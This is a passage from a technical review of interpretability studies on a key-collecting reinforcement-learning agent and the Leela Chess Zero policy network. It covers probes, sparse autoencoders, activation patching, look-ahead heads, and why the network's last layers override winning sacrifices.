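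The same thirteen channels also might not matter in another copy of the network. The author saved 60 copies during training and took most results from one of them. The gating pattern appears in other copies, but the roles of individual channels differ between copies.

### The target first and the direction later

The thesis also describes linear probes trained on each layer to predict which object the agent was pursuing and which direction it should move in.

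| Layer, from input to output | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

Accuracy for the target peaks in conv3a, among the convolutional layers, while accuracy for the direction peaks in fc2, a fully connected layer. The thesis infers that the network first identifies its target and then computes how to move toward it. This is a division by stage of processing, and every target passes through the same stages. An engineer could hope to find where the network selects a target, but not a separate part for each key that could be removed without affecting the others.

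Direction plausibly comes late because the right move depends on the positions of both the agent and the target, which can be too far apart for the early layers to connect. However, the stages are not sharply separated. A probe can already read direction with 63.6% accuracy in conv3a, less than four points below the peak, and accuracy drops in conv4a before rising again. A probe for the next move also cannot show whether the network represents any later part of the route.

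Two numbers in the table are puzzling. The thesis says that fc3 compresses its information into the final action probabilities and an estimate of future reward. If so, a probe should easily read the direction there, yet it does no better than chance. The probe for the target also fails in conv1a, although thirteen channels in that layer are more than 90% accurate as detectors: five for blue keys, five for red keys and three for the gem. A linear probe on the whole layer could have used those channels. Perhaps detecting an object is easier than telling whether it is the current target, or perhaps the probes did not train well. Either way, the general trend is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

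The detectors are specialized channels at the very beginning of the network, so the claim that the network shares its channels between targets applies only after later layers combine the detectors' signals.

### Looking for specialists behind the shared channels

A channel that responds to four objects might carry four separate signals that overlap. To check, the author trained sparse autoencoders on conv3a and conv4a. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, so each feature may stand for one thing. Each autoencoder had four times as many features as its layer had channels, and the author trained five per layer in case one run gave an unusual result.

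When the autoencoders' reconstructions replaced the original activations, the agent performed at 102% of its original level for conv3a and 99.6% for conv4a. The autoencoders had therefore preserved what the agent needed, but they had not separated the targets into different features. Setting a single feature to different values at one location could send the agent toward different objects, as setting a single channel could. The thesis concludes that the shared encoding is a real property of the network.

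That conclusion is plausible but stronger than the test supports. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, a study of robot-control models, notes that a learned feature is not guaranteed to match a single human concept. Near-perfect reconstruction may also mean that the pressure to use few features was too weak to separate the signals. The thesis author acknowledges that most of the successful edits used values well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. Those edits show how the weights respond to extreme inputs, which may have little to do with how the agent normally picks a target. The author puts more weight on clamping values to zero, because zero is within the normal range.

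Sparse autoencoders have found more specialized features in another game-playing agent. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an agent that sorts shapes into buckets under a hidden rule. One feature is active when the agent starts an episode by sending circles to bucket 1, which succeeds about half the time because the agent does not yet know the rule. Sparse autoencoders can therefore produce features with simple descriptions in this general kind of agent. This gives the Heist result some weight, but the autoencoders used on the Heist agent could still be flawed.

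### One target or several

The thesis contrasts its shared channels with the "dedicated" cheese channels of the maze network, and suggests that agents with several goals may represent them differently from agents with one. It says researchers could retarget the mouse by ablating individual cheese channels, which overstates what Mini and colleagues found. They succeeded in retargeting the mouse by writing in a false location, not by ablating channels.

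The contrast may not exist, because in a maze that contains only cheese, a channel for cheese looks the same as a channel for the current goal. If Mini and colleagues had trained their mouse to collect cheese and then bread, channel 55 might have marked both, at different activation levels.

Even if the difference is real, the number of goals need not be its cause. The maze network has 15 convolutional layers and the Heist network has five, so the smaller one may share channels because it has fewer of them. The maze network trained on 100,000 levels, while the Heist network had an unlimited supply. Variety in training may affect how easy a network is to interpret, and *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of an agent that plays the platform game CoinRun, presents diverse environments as what makes its analysis possible. Unlike the mouse, the Heist agent also has to keep track of its progress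 through a sequence. Training the same five-layer network twice, once on levels with only a gem and once on levels with all the keys, would come much closer to isolating the effect of the number of goals.

The thesis, which grew out of an earlier collaboration with Paul Colognese and Narmeen Oozeer, names replication in other environments and architectures as the most critical next step. In Heist, an offset may simply make the agent act as if it had already taken the blue key, so it remains unclear whether the offset changes the agent's beliefs or its motivation. *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* describes a different key-collecting experiment whose design could help answer this question. Every level contains one blue key, one purple key and one of some other colour, and the episode ends when the agent picks up any of them. Training alternates between phases that reward the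 blue key highly and phases that reward the purple one highly. Researchers could show the network the same level after each kind of phase and compare its activations. Because the keys and walls would be identical, a difference that reliably followed the reward could not come from a change in what the agent sees.

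## The chess network and the squares and heads that carry future moves

Jenner and colleagues tested whether the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents moves beyond the next one. The experiments on the mouse and the key-collecting agent concerned only where an agent was heading. Chess suits the question because a first move often makes sense only because of a later one. For example, putting a knight where a pawn can take it is a blunder, unless the capture allows checkmate.

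### From 64 squares to one move

"Leela" here means the policy network without the engine's tree search. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about as many as the small version of the language model GPT-2. In every layer, each of the 64 squares has 768 activations. Each layer has 24 attention heads, for a total of 360, and each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of receiving and sending squares.

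At the end, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every possible move and converts the scores into probabilities. A move runs from a source square, where the piece starts, to a target square, where it lands, and its logit depends only on the final activations at those two squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might similarly keep information about later moves on those moves' source or target squares, though nothing in the architecture requires it to.

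This version of Leela learned to reproduce the results of tree searches that an earlier model had run, so training favoured any internal computation that could substitute for a search. A bot that plays with a slightly smaller policy network has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best human players.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

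A network might look ahead only when simpler rules are not enough, so Jenner and colleagues used tactical puzzles from Lichess. Each puzzle has one winning first move and comes with its principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides. They count each player's turn as one move, so the "third move" is the starting player's second. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook goes to h4 with checkmate. The target squares of the three moves are g6, g6 and h4.

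Many Lichess puzzles are easy to solve by pattern matching. To remove these, the team dropped every puzzle in which a weaker chess network with 390,000 parameters gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves. They also dropped puzzles in which Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%. Finally, they kept only puzzles in which the weaker network gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that there was one obvious reply and only one third move to look for. These conditions reduced about 900,000 puzzles to 22,500.

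Activation patching also needs a second, altered position for each puzzle. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving one other piece. They kept alterations that cut Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10% but hardly affected the weaker network's probability for it. From those, they chose the one that changed the weaker network's output the least. The patches therefore target computations that Leela performs and the weaker network does not. In a forum post about the work, Jenner recalled that the first results, on unfiltered puzzles, were noisy and often small, and that filtering with the weaker network immediately made them cleaner.

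The filter makes the evidence cleaner but the claim narrower. The puzzles are 2.5% of the original set, and Jenner and colleagues do not say that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their results can't be used to estimate how much look-ahead contributes in an ordinary game. The filter doesn't exclude rules of thumb either, because Leela has 280 times as many parameters as the weaker network and can store subtler ones.

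Keeping only the puzzles that Leela solves narrows the claim further. Jenner and colleagues explain in the conference version that a failed puzzle gives researchers no particular line to look for, because there are many wrong continuations and only one right one. The filter may also have removed puzzles in which Leela found the solution and then rejected it, a conflict that *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes.

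The filter also selects for sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first two moves have the same target square, usually because the player offers a piece and the opponent takes it. The figure for the original puzzles is 47%. All the main effects are weaker in the remaining 17% of the selected puzzles, so the averages mostly reflect how Leela handles a sacrifice and its follow-up.

### The square where the third move lands

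Jenner and colleagues measure damage to Leela's output in log odds. If the network gives the correct move a probability p, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A drop of 1.88 in log odds multiplies the odds by e^−1.88, or about 0.153, which would take a probability of 50% to about 13%. The same drop would take a probability of 90% to about 58%, leaving the correct move as Leela's first choice.

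The team patched one square in one layer at a time, replacing its activations with those from the altered position. In the early layers, patching the altered square has the largest effect, because the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers, the target square of the first move has the largest effect, because the network computes that move's logit from it. In the middle layers, patching the target square of the third move has a large effect. In layer 10, it lowers the log odds of the correct *first* move by 1.88 on average.

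For comparison, the team excluded the altered square and the two target squares, then found the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle. Their effects average only 0.55, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 37%. Picking the worst square separately for each puzzle inflates this average, so the gap is good evidence that the third move's target is special.

The effect is large where it occurs, but Jenner told AXRP that some puzzles showed none, even after the filtering. The team examined some of these by hand and could explain many of them, though Jenner acknowledged that this might not convince a reader.

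The target square of the second move is not comparably important, which is odd if the network works through the line one move at a time. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or that removing the opponent's best reply may have little effect because it doesn't make the player's first move any worse. They do not know which explanation is right, or why the network seems to use target squares more than source squares.

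### One attention weight out of 4,096

Information stored at h4 can influence the choice of knight to g6 only if some part of the network moves it to the squares where that move's logit is computed. To find that part, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each head in turn. One head, L12H12 (the twelfth head in the twelfth layer), had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest attention weight moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. They call this moving information "backward in time" because what the network has computed about a later move reaches the square of an earlier one.

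They then set that one weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights in the head together did much less. The whole network has about 1.5 million attention weights, so the effect is very concentrated, comparable in scale to the single activation that sent the mouse to a false target. The experimenter could choose the mouse's target, but zeroing the weight in L12H12 only makes Leela's best move less likely, without directing the network to any particular alternative.

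The relay is also far from complete. In most puzzles, zeroing the weight has an effect of less than 1.5, and in about 70% of them some other weight in the same head is larger. Much of the information about the third move's target probably reaches the output by other routes, or other heads make up for the loss. When the first two moves have different targets, the result reverses, and zeroing the single weight does less damage than zeroing the other 4,095. Jenner and colleagues suggest that L12H12 may do a different job in those positions.

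Leela also estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, using a separate final stage on top of the same 15 layers. In the conference version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues repeat the experiments with the win estimate in place of the move probability and find much the same pattern. Disabling L12H12 lowers the log odds of a win by 0.49, about as much as it lowers those of the correct move. The relay therefore affects both what Leela plays and how it rates the position.

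### Heads that follow the pieces

To recognize that a rook on h4 would give checkmate, Leela must compute which squares the rook would attack from there. Its piece-movement heads could do this. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by inspecting attention patterns in random positions. These 78 heads are about 22% of the network's 360 and are spread fairly evenly over all 15 layers.

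The team left out kings, pawns and queens for practical reasons. Few puzzles in the set begin with a king move. Pawns capture differently from how they advance, and separate heads seem to handle the two kinds of move. Leela has at most a few queen heads, perhaps because it combines rook and bishop heads to cover the queen's moves.

To test whether these heads help with look-ahead, the team blocked information leaving the third move's target square, but only in heads for the piece that makes that move. In the example, they zeroed the weights that carry information out of h4 in all the rook heads. They left the connection between h4 and d4, the rook's starting square, intact so that the network could still represent the move but not its consequences. They used puzzles whose principal variation continues past the third move, so that there were further consequences to compute.

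The log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the same square in the heads for other pieces had little effect, as did blocking a random square. The first control is more informative because it shows that the damage depends on the kind of piece that will arrive on h4, and that not just any interference with that square does harm.

For a rook, this intervention removes 63 weights in each of 29 heads, or 1,827 in total, whereas the experiment on the relay in L12H12 removed one. It impairs Leela's performance on many more puzzles, but it does not identify a compact place where Leela analyses consequences. Jenner and colleagues also think that the piece-movement heads probably serve many simpler functions, and that many other heads contribute to look-ahead without specializing in one piece. For example, a rook head could help the network detect which pieces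 a rook attacks on the current board. Switching off all the rook heads would then remove much more than the analysis of future rook moves. The relay does well on the test of concentration, but the part of the process that would evaluate a line fails both that test and the test of specificity.

### Reading the third move with a probe

Patching shows that the third move's target holds something important, but not what it holds. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to find that square from Leela's activations. They modelled it on L12H12, which gives a high attention weight to the pair formed by the first and third targets. The probe takes the first target, t₁, as given and assigns a probability to each square y as the third target, t₃:

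P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [ U h(y) · V h(t₁) + c ]

Here h(y) is the list of 768 activations at square y, and h(t₁) is the list at the first target. U and V are learned tables of weights that reduce each list to 32 numbers, and c is a learned constant. The dot multiplies the two shorter lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives a single score for how well the two squares match. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For example, if there were only three squares, with scores of 5, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 94%, 5% and 2%. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each of the two activation lists.

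A second probe of the same form predicts the third move's source square from its target square. The team trained both probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the target square mostly rises from layer to layer and peaks at 92% after layer 12. The same probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights reaches 15%.

The baseline shows that training made the third move easy to read from the activations, but not that the activations contain a plan. A trained network might mark squares from which a rook would attack the enemy king, and a probe could combine such marks into a good guess about the third move. The 92% figure also applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and in which the line is nearly forced. Jenner said in the AXRP interview that he would worry about any claim about the network's mechanism based on the probe alone.

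The team tried to connect the probe to behaviour by subtracting its direction from the activations. This often harms Leela's play, but so do random changes. Jenner also said they had no result in which adding a vector from the probe made Leela choose a different move. A person can read the third move from the network with some confidence, but nobody has shown that writing in a new third move changes the first move to match. Leela's future moves are therefore less accessible to editing than the cheese in the mouse's network.

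### Look-ahead or a long pattern

A commenter on the forum post by Jenner and colleagues proposes that Leela recognizes patterns that span several moves, without stepping through the positions that would arise. It might learn, for example, that knight to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a bishop or queen covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-file. The rook's route to h4 would be part of the pattern, so h4 would affect the output and a probe could find it.

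This explanation fits the patching and probing results well, and it is also consistent with the rook heads if matching the pattern includes verifying that a rook on h4 would attack the king. But a network that represents a rook on h4, computes what it would attack and uses the result to choose a knight move is already looking ahead. The disagreement is therefore about how general this computation is. A network that had memorized each pattern separately would need many examples of every kind of tactic, while a general procedure would apply the same steps even to lines that were rare or absent in training.

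In the post, Jenner calls it quite unlikely that Leela contains a general search procedure that could be given a different goal. He points out that a network could search for good moves without representing the aim of winning anywhere. Such a network would not be an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. The evidence also doesn't show the order in which Leela computes. Leela might start from an attractive checkmate and look for a way to prepare it, or start from a possible first move and examine what follows.

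### Five and seven moves deep

If Leela has a general look-ahead mechanism, it should work at more than one depth. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) used the same network and mostly the same methods to look for the fifth and seventh moves of the principal variation. These are the player's third and fourth moves, counting the current one as the first. Cruz reused the earlier puzzles for lines of three and five moves and collected about 2,200 more for lines of seven.

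Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square, writing one digit per move and repeating the digit when moves go to the same square. The knight sacrifice on g6, the capture on g6, and rook to h4 form a 112 puzzle. This sorting shows how uneven the average results are.

| Puzzle type | Course of the line | Effect of patching the third move's target | Heads that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
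| 112 | The opponent captures on the first target, then the player moves elsewhere | Strong | L12H12 |
| 123 | All three moves have different targets | Moderate | None |
| 122 | The player's second move lands where the opponent has just moved | Weak | None |
| 111 | All three moves have the same target | Impossible to separate from the first | L11H10 and L11H13 |

Patching the whole of L12H12 lowers the log odds by an average of 0.73 across 112 puzzles, the largest effect of any head in any of the four types. The two heads in the last row remain unexplained. Cruz's patching shows that they matter, but blocking their connections between the squares of the line has little effect.

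The same ordering appears at the fifth move. In 11223 puzzles, where the player makes two sacrifices on different squares and then moves to a third, patching the final square has a strong effect, as it does after a single sacrifice. When the fifth move lands where the opponent has just moved, as in 11233, the effect is barely visible. L12H12 follows this pattern too. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the fifth move's target directly to the targets of the first and third moves.

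Cruz infers that the network has learned mechanisms that respond to the relation between successive moves, wherever those moves occur in the line. This is some of the best evidence that the network doesn't memorize a separate pattern for every tactic, because one head does a similar job at different depths. But in 12334 puzzles, L12H12 mainly carries information from the third move, although the rule predicts the fifth, and in 12344 puzzles the head seems to do something else entirely.

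The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker. Patching its target square has a small effect in most types of puzzle, and in the type for which Cruz reports the probe in most detail, the probe does only slightly better than it does on a random network. Because long puzzles are scarce, Cruz also had to relax the filter, allowing puzzles where the weaker network assigns the correct first move a probability of up to 20%. Cruz describes seven moves as near the limit of the network's look-ahead. "Up to seven moves ahead" is therefore accurate as an outer bound, but the evidence is strong only through the fifth move.

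Probes could also read the opponent's second and fourth moves from the activations, although patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect. The fourth move was harder to read than the player's own fifth. The network may use the opponent's replies in a way that patching one square at a time cannot detect, or the information may be present but unused.

Two more heads also relay information to the first move. L12H17 contributes mainly in longer lines and is more active when the line does not end in checkmate, while L12H12 is more active when it does. L13H3 plays a smaller part in some other five-move puzzles. Disabling L12H12 would therefore mostly impair Leela's look-ahead in sacrifices that lead to checkmate, and other heads would still carry later moves in other kinds of position.

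### Two lines on the same board

All the experiments so far follow one line per puzzle, and Jenner and colleagues listed this among their main limitations. To test whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz needed positions with two. The conditions were strict:

- Leela gives at least 30% to each of two first moves, and one of them begins the principal variation.
- In each line, it gives at least 70% to the expected reply and to the player's next move.
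- The four squares where the player's pieces land are all different.
- The principal variation has three moves and does not end in checkmate.

Of the 4,062,423 puzzles in the database, about 600 met these and a few further conditions. Cruz reports detailed results for four types of puzzle, with 36 to 111 examples of each.

Patching the target square of the *first* move in one line (B) consistently makes Leela more likely to start the other line (A), and vice versa. This is expected, because the network computes the logit of B's first move from that square. Patching the target of B's *third* move is more informative. It often has the same effect, so damaging the follow-up in one line also pushes Leela toward the first move of the other. In these puzzles, L12H12 appears to carry information from the third move's target to the first move's target within each line, but not between lines.

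Cruz concludes that the network considers several sequences of moves. The results support this in a limited sense, as they suggest that information about two later moves is present at once and that each affects the choice of first move. Since Leela plays only one of the two lines, it must sometimes represent moves it will not make. Jenner and colleagues could not show this, and having more than one candidate is the first requirement for search.

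This result does not show that the network compares the candidates, because Leela's move probabilities must add up to 100% and lowering one move's score (logit) raises the probability of the others. Suppose that A and B each have 45% and all other moves share 10%. If a patch lowers B's logit by 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged, A rises to about 63% without the network comparing A with B. A policy that scored each first move separately by rules of thumb would show the same shift. Cruz reports log odds, which include this effect. Reporting the raw logits of the two moves would help, because if damage to line B raised the logit of A's first move, the lines would have to interact inside the network.

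The small numbers and the selection of puzzles also call for caution. In half to two thirds of the puzzles, Leela noticeably favored one line before any patching. Cruz also wanted to examine positions with two different first moves that both lead to checkmate, but the Lichess database seemed to contain none with the right pattern. L12H12 did connect squares from different lines in positions built by hand, but Leela did not always choose either checkmate in these positions and may never have been trained on similar ones. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

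An earlier, unpublished trial by Jenner's team comes closer to testing whether Leela compares alternative moves. Jenner said on AXRP that they set up a few puzzles in which either of two first moves starts a winning sequence, then tracked Leela's estimate of the position. Interfering with one of the moves left the estimate high, but interfering with both made it fall by more than the sum of the separate effects. Jenner took this as a sign that the network computes something like a logical "or", or a maximum over the two lines. A search also takes a maximum over possible moves when it values a position by its best continuation.

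This trial avoids the problem with Cruz's test, because the estimate of the position does not divide a fixed total among the moves. But the team did not find a way to collect enough suitable puzzles to run it systematically. The results would also need to be measured in log odds, because probabilities could make a sum look like a maximum. If each winning line simply added 3 to the log odds of a win, starting from −1, Leela would give a 99% chance of winning with both lines intact, 88% with one and 27% with neither. The probability would stay high after the first interference and collapse after the second, although the network had only added two numbers. Log odds would distinguish the two explanations, because a sum would fall by 3 each time, while a maximum would hardly change until both lines were gone.

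## The same chess network and the solutions its last layers overrule

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead only in puzzles that Leela solves, so their results don't show what happens inside the network when it fails. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) first asked more broadly whether a network refines its answer gradually from layer to layer. Their 2026 revision, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, concentrates on puzzles in which an earlier layer favours the winning move but the output does not.

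### Reading a move from every layer

Leela turns its activations into move probabilities only after the last of its 15 layers. The *logit lens* applies that final stage to the activations from an earlier layer, which shows what the network would play if the remaining layers contributed nothing. This can work because a transformer layer adds its results to the activations it receives instead of replacing them, so each square's list of numbers keeps roughly the same format throughout. Each layer makes two such additions, first from an attention step that brings in information from other squares, then from a feed-forward step that processes each square by itself.

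In many transformers, one can simply skip the later layers. Leela has an older design that rescales the running total after every addition. If x is the list of activations for one square, a layer computes

x′ = N(αx + A), and then x″ = N(αx′ + F).

Here A is the result of the attention step, F is the result of the feed-forward step, and α is a constant of about 2.34. N is the rescaling, which gives the list a standard average and spread and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Activations that skipped the remaining rescalings would not be in the form that the final stage expects. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set A and F to zero in all later layers but kept the rescalings. To read layer 12, for example, they remove the four additions in layers 13 and 14 and leave the four rescalings in place. (They number the layers from 0 to 14.)

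One could instead train a separate decoder for each layer so that its readings come closer to the final output, but this would penalize the disagreements the team wanted to study.

A reading from a middle layer could still be meaningless, because Leela never had to choose moves from those layers during training. To check, the team held a tournament between the layers, with each playing its top move, starting from 200 standard openings.

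| Move read after | Input | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 351 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

The rating rises by 642 points up to layer 5, by only 89 over the next five layers, and by 1,186 over the last four. The final layer alone adds 598 points, and a player with that lead over an opponent should score about 97%.

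The middle layers' ranking of the legal moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking until around layer 12, so it is not an early approximation of the output. In one mate-in-two that Leela solves, the winning knight sacrifice is the top move at layer 6, a losing queen check leads at layers 9 and 10, and a rook move leads at layer 12. The knight sacrifice then returns to the top and finishes with 88%.

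### Solved in the middle and lost at the end

In a *forgotten puzzle*, the correct first move is the top choice after some earlier layer but not in the output. In one example, capturing on f1 with the queen gives check and leads to mate on the next move. The capture has a probability of 88% after layer 12, 31% after layer 13 and 6% in the output, where the top choice is a quiet queen move to c8, at 37%.

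Using the same kind of filter for hard, forcing lines as the original look-ahead study, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones for comparison. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if Leela assigns a probability above 50% to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves are on the board. Leela can therefore finish the combination if someone else plays the first move. Forgetting is less common in puzzles without this filter. The percentages they report imply that, in a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela forgets roughly 450 and fails at about 700 more that no layer solved.

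In the filtered set, 87.3% of forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, meaning that the player's material balance drops below its starting value at some point in the line. The first move is a check in 76.9% and a capture in 77.9%, but Leela replaces it with a quiet move in 68.3% of the puzzles. The filter favours sacrifices, so the general set gives a fairer comparison. There, sacrifices occur in 57% of forgotten puzzles and 26% of solved ones.

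Leela's win estimate, which comes from a stage called the value head, seems to contradict Leela's choice of moves. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the estimate is higher after the correct move than after the move Leela chooses. In the example, it is 99.8% after the queen capture and less than 1% after the move to c8.

That comparison requires running the network twice more, each time on a position where the first move has already been played. On the puzzle position itself, the value head's average estimate of a win is only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% for solved puzzles. The 21.6% estimate rises to 75.6% after the correct move is played. So in the forward pass that chooses the move, both of Leela's outputs miss the win. The 97.0% figure shows that the network can recognize the win one move later, which is an easier task.

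### The look-ahead tests repeated

A correct answer in a middle layer may also be luck. In the example, the winning queen capture already has 46% of the probability after layer 0, when the network has hardly begun to combine information across the board. Three losing queen captures share another 52%. The early layers favour many kinds of captures, and most forgotten solutions begin with a capture.

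To find out whether look-ahead contributes, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, attention and probing experiments on the forgotten puzzles. As before, patching the target square of the third move does unusual damage in the middle and later layers. The effect fades after layer 11, as information moves to the target square of the first move.

The relay in L12H12 also affects forgotten puzzles. Zeroing the one attention weight that connects the two squares lowers the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of them, it lowers the log odds more than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the queen example, it cuts the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Leela doesn't play the move, but the probability it gives the move still depends on information about later moves. Two other heads that Cruz identified, L12H17 and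 L13H3, show the same pattern, while L11H10 and L11H13 have no visible effect.

The patching and ablation effects are somewhat smaller than on solved puzzles. The team attributes this to the correct move's lower starting probability, which can't drop as far. Log odds have no lower limit in principle, but in the queen example Leela gives even hopeless moves about 0.2%, so the winning move has less room to fall than it would from 50%.

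Probes find the third move with up to 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles and 90% on solved ones, close to the original 92%. Probes on a network with random weights also do worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap probably comes from those positions being harder to predict. The 79% figure also depends on the researchers supplying the correct first target, which Leela's own output does not give on the forgotten puzzles.

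These tests show that look-ahead is active, but a middle layer could still have found the move without it. The team therefore took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move ranked first after layer 13. Zeroing the relay weight in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% when the team zeroed the head's largest other attention weight instead. When they also cut the matching connection in L13H3, which partly backs up L12H12, the figure rose to 44.4%, against 7.5% for the equivalent control.

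In a substantial share of these puzzles, the solution at layer 13 depends on look-ahead. In more than half, it persists without either relay, either because the information has other routes or because a simpler preference for checks and captures is enough. The team treats its percentages as lower bounds because the information may have other routes. Like the original experiments, these experiments cannot rule out a long memorized pattern.

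### The last step of the last layer

The logit lens can also be applied between a layer's attention and feed-forward steps. After the final layer's attention step, the correct move still ranks first in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles. By definition, it ranks first in none of them after the feed-forward step, so in that 63.4% the feed-forward step overrides the correct move.

The attention step just before it appears to help. At the end of layer 13, the correct move leads in only 43.7% of forgotten puzzles, so this step restores more solutions than it loses. The feed-forward step then removes all of them. It processes each square separately, so it can only change how the information already collected at each square affects the move. Its output is also exceptionally large compared with that of earlier layers.

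This is a fairly precise location for most of the puzzles, but Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how the network implements the winning preference. In the other 36.6% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move loses its lead before the last step. The queen example shows that the decline can start a layer earlier, since the capture falls from 88% to 31% during layer 13.

### Steering away from safe play

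Since Leela tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, the team suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they used the handwritten evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program from 2016. Each term gives a position a number for something a person can interpret, such as the safety of a king. A layer's preference for a term c is the average change in c over the legal moves, weighted by the probability p(m) that the layer gives to each move m:

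preference = sum over m of p(m) × [ c(after m) − c(before m) ]

Suppose a layer gives 25% probability to a move that improves king safety by 40 points and 75% to one that reduces it by 20. Its preference is 0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 20 = −5. If a later layer swaps the two probabilities, the preference becomes 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 20 = +25.

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers tend to favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

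That trend could be harmless, so Sandmann and colleagues tried to reverse it. For each term and layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would alter the preference of the final output, and averaged the result into one direction of 768 numbers. They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations at all 64 squares:

h′ = h + α × s × v

Here h is a square's activation vector, v is the direction scaled to a length of 1, s is the average length of the activation vectors in that layer, and α sets the strength of the edit (a different quantity from the constant in the layer formula). The best setting used α = −0.5 at layer 13 to reduce the emphasis on countering the opponent's threats. The added vector is therefore half as long as a typical activation vector in that layer, which is a large edit.

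With this edit, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which the team had used to choose the setting. On the general set, it solved 92.4% of puzzles, up from 88.6%. It solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. Using random directions instead helped much less.

The result is strong evidence that the solutions can be recovered, but weaker evidence about what had suppressed them. With the same edit, Leela also solves 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved, so the edit does more than remove an override. Puzzles are unusual positions in which bold moves tend to be right. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any change that made Leela favor bold moves would probably raise its score.

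The team checked whether its safety terms were merely stand-ins for these kinds of move. Terms that better distinguish captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves tend to recover more forgotten puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. But three of the four safety terms recover more than this relationship predicts, and the term for the opponent's threats exceeds its prediction by more than any of the other 30 terms tested. The fourth, for the safety of the player's own king, exceeds its prediction only slightly.

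Steering at layer 2 is more clearly linked to the override. An edit there that puts more weight on exposing the enemy king recovers 240 forgotten puzzles. The probability of the correct move stays close to its usual path until the final layer, where about three quarters of the gain in log odds appears. The edit therefore seems to work mainly by weakening the override, even though it is made twelve layers earlier.

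"Safe play" remains a human label for whatever the network has learned. The Stockfish terms are proxies that score a position immediately after one move. A queen sacrifice that forces mate can look reckless by that measure, even though it is the safest move.

### What the training target would have been

Leela was trained to predict how often a tree search would visit each possible move, not to solve puzzles. The search can be wrong, which might explain why Leela discards these solutions. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every puzzle with the settings used to generate Leela's training data.

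On forgotten puzzles, the search gives the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, and that move gets the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the target would have pushed Leela toward the solution. The failure therefore comes from the network rather than the target it was trained to match.

The final layer probably makes this mistake because its changes help in other positions. Its move probabilities are closer to the training target than layer 13's on more than 92% of solved puzzles, while layer 13's are closer on 77.5% of forgotten puzzles. The network uses the same weights for every position, so training can preserve a preference that improves play on average even if it spoils some rare combinations.

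In the complete engine, the tree search usually corrects the last layers' mistake. It finds the correct move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when limited to 8 positions, and in 97.8% when allowed 800. A search that takes its move probabilities from layer 13 does better on these puzzles at every limit tested. Its advantage shrinks as the limit rises, because the search evaluates the position after the sacrifice, which the value head usually rates as winning.

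### Predicting the move from the mechanism

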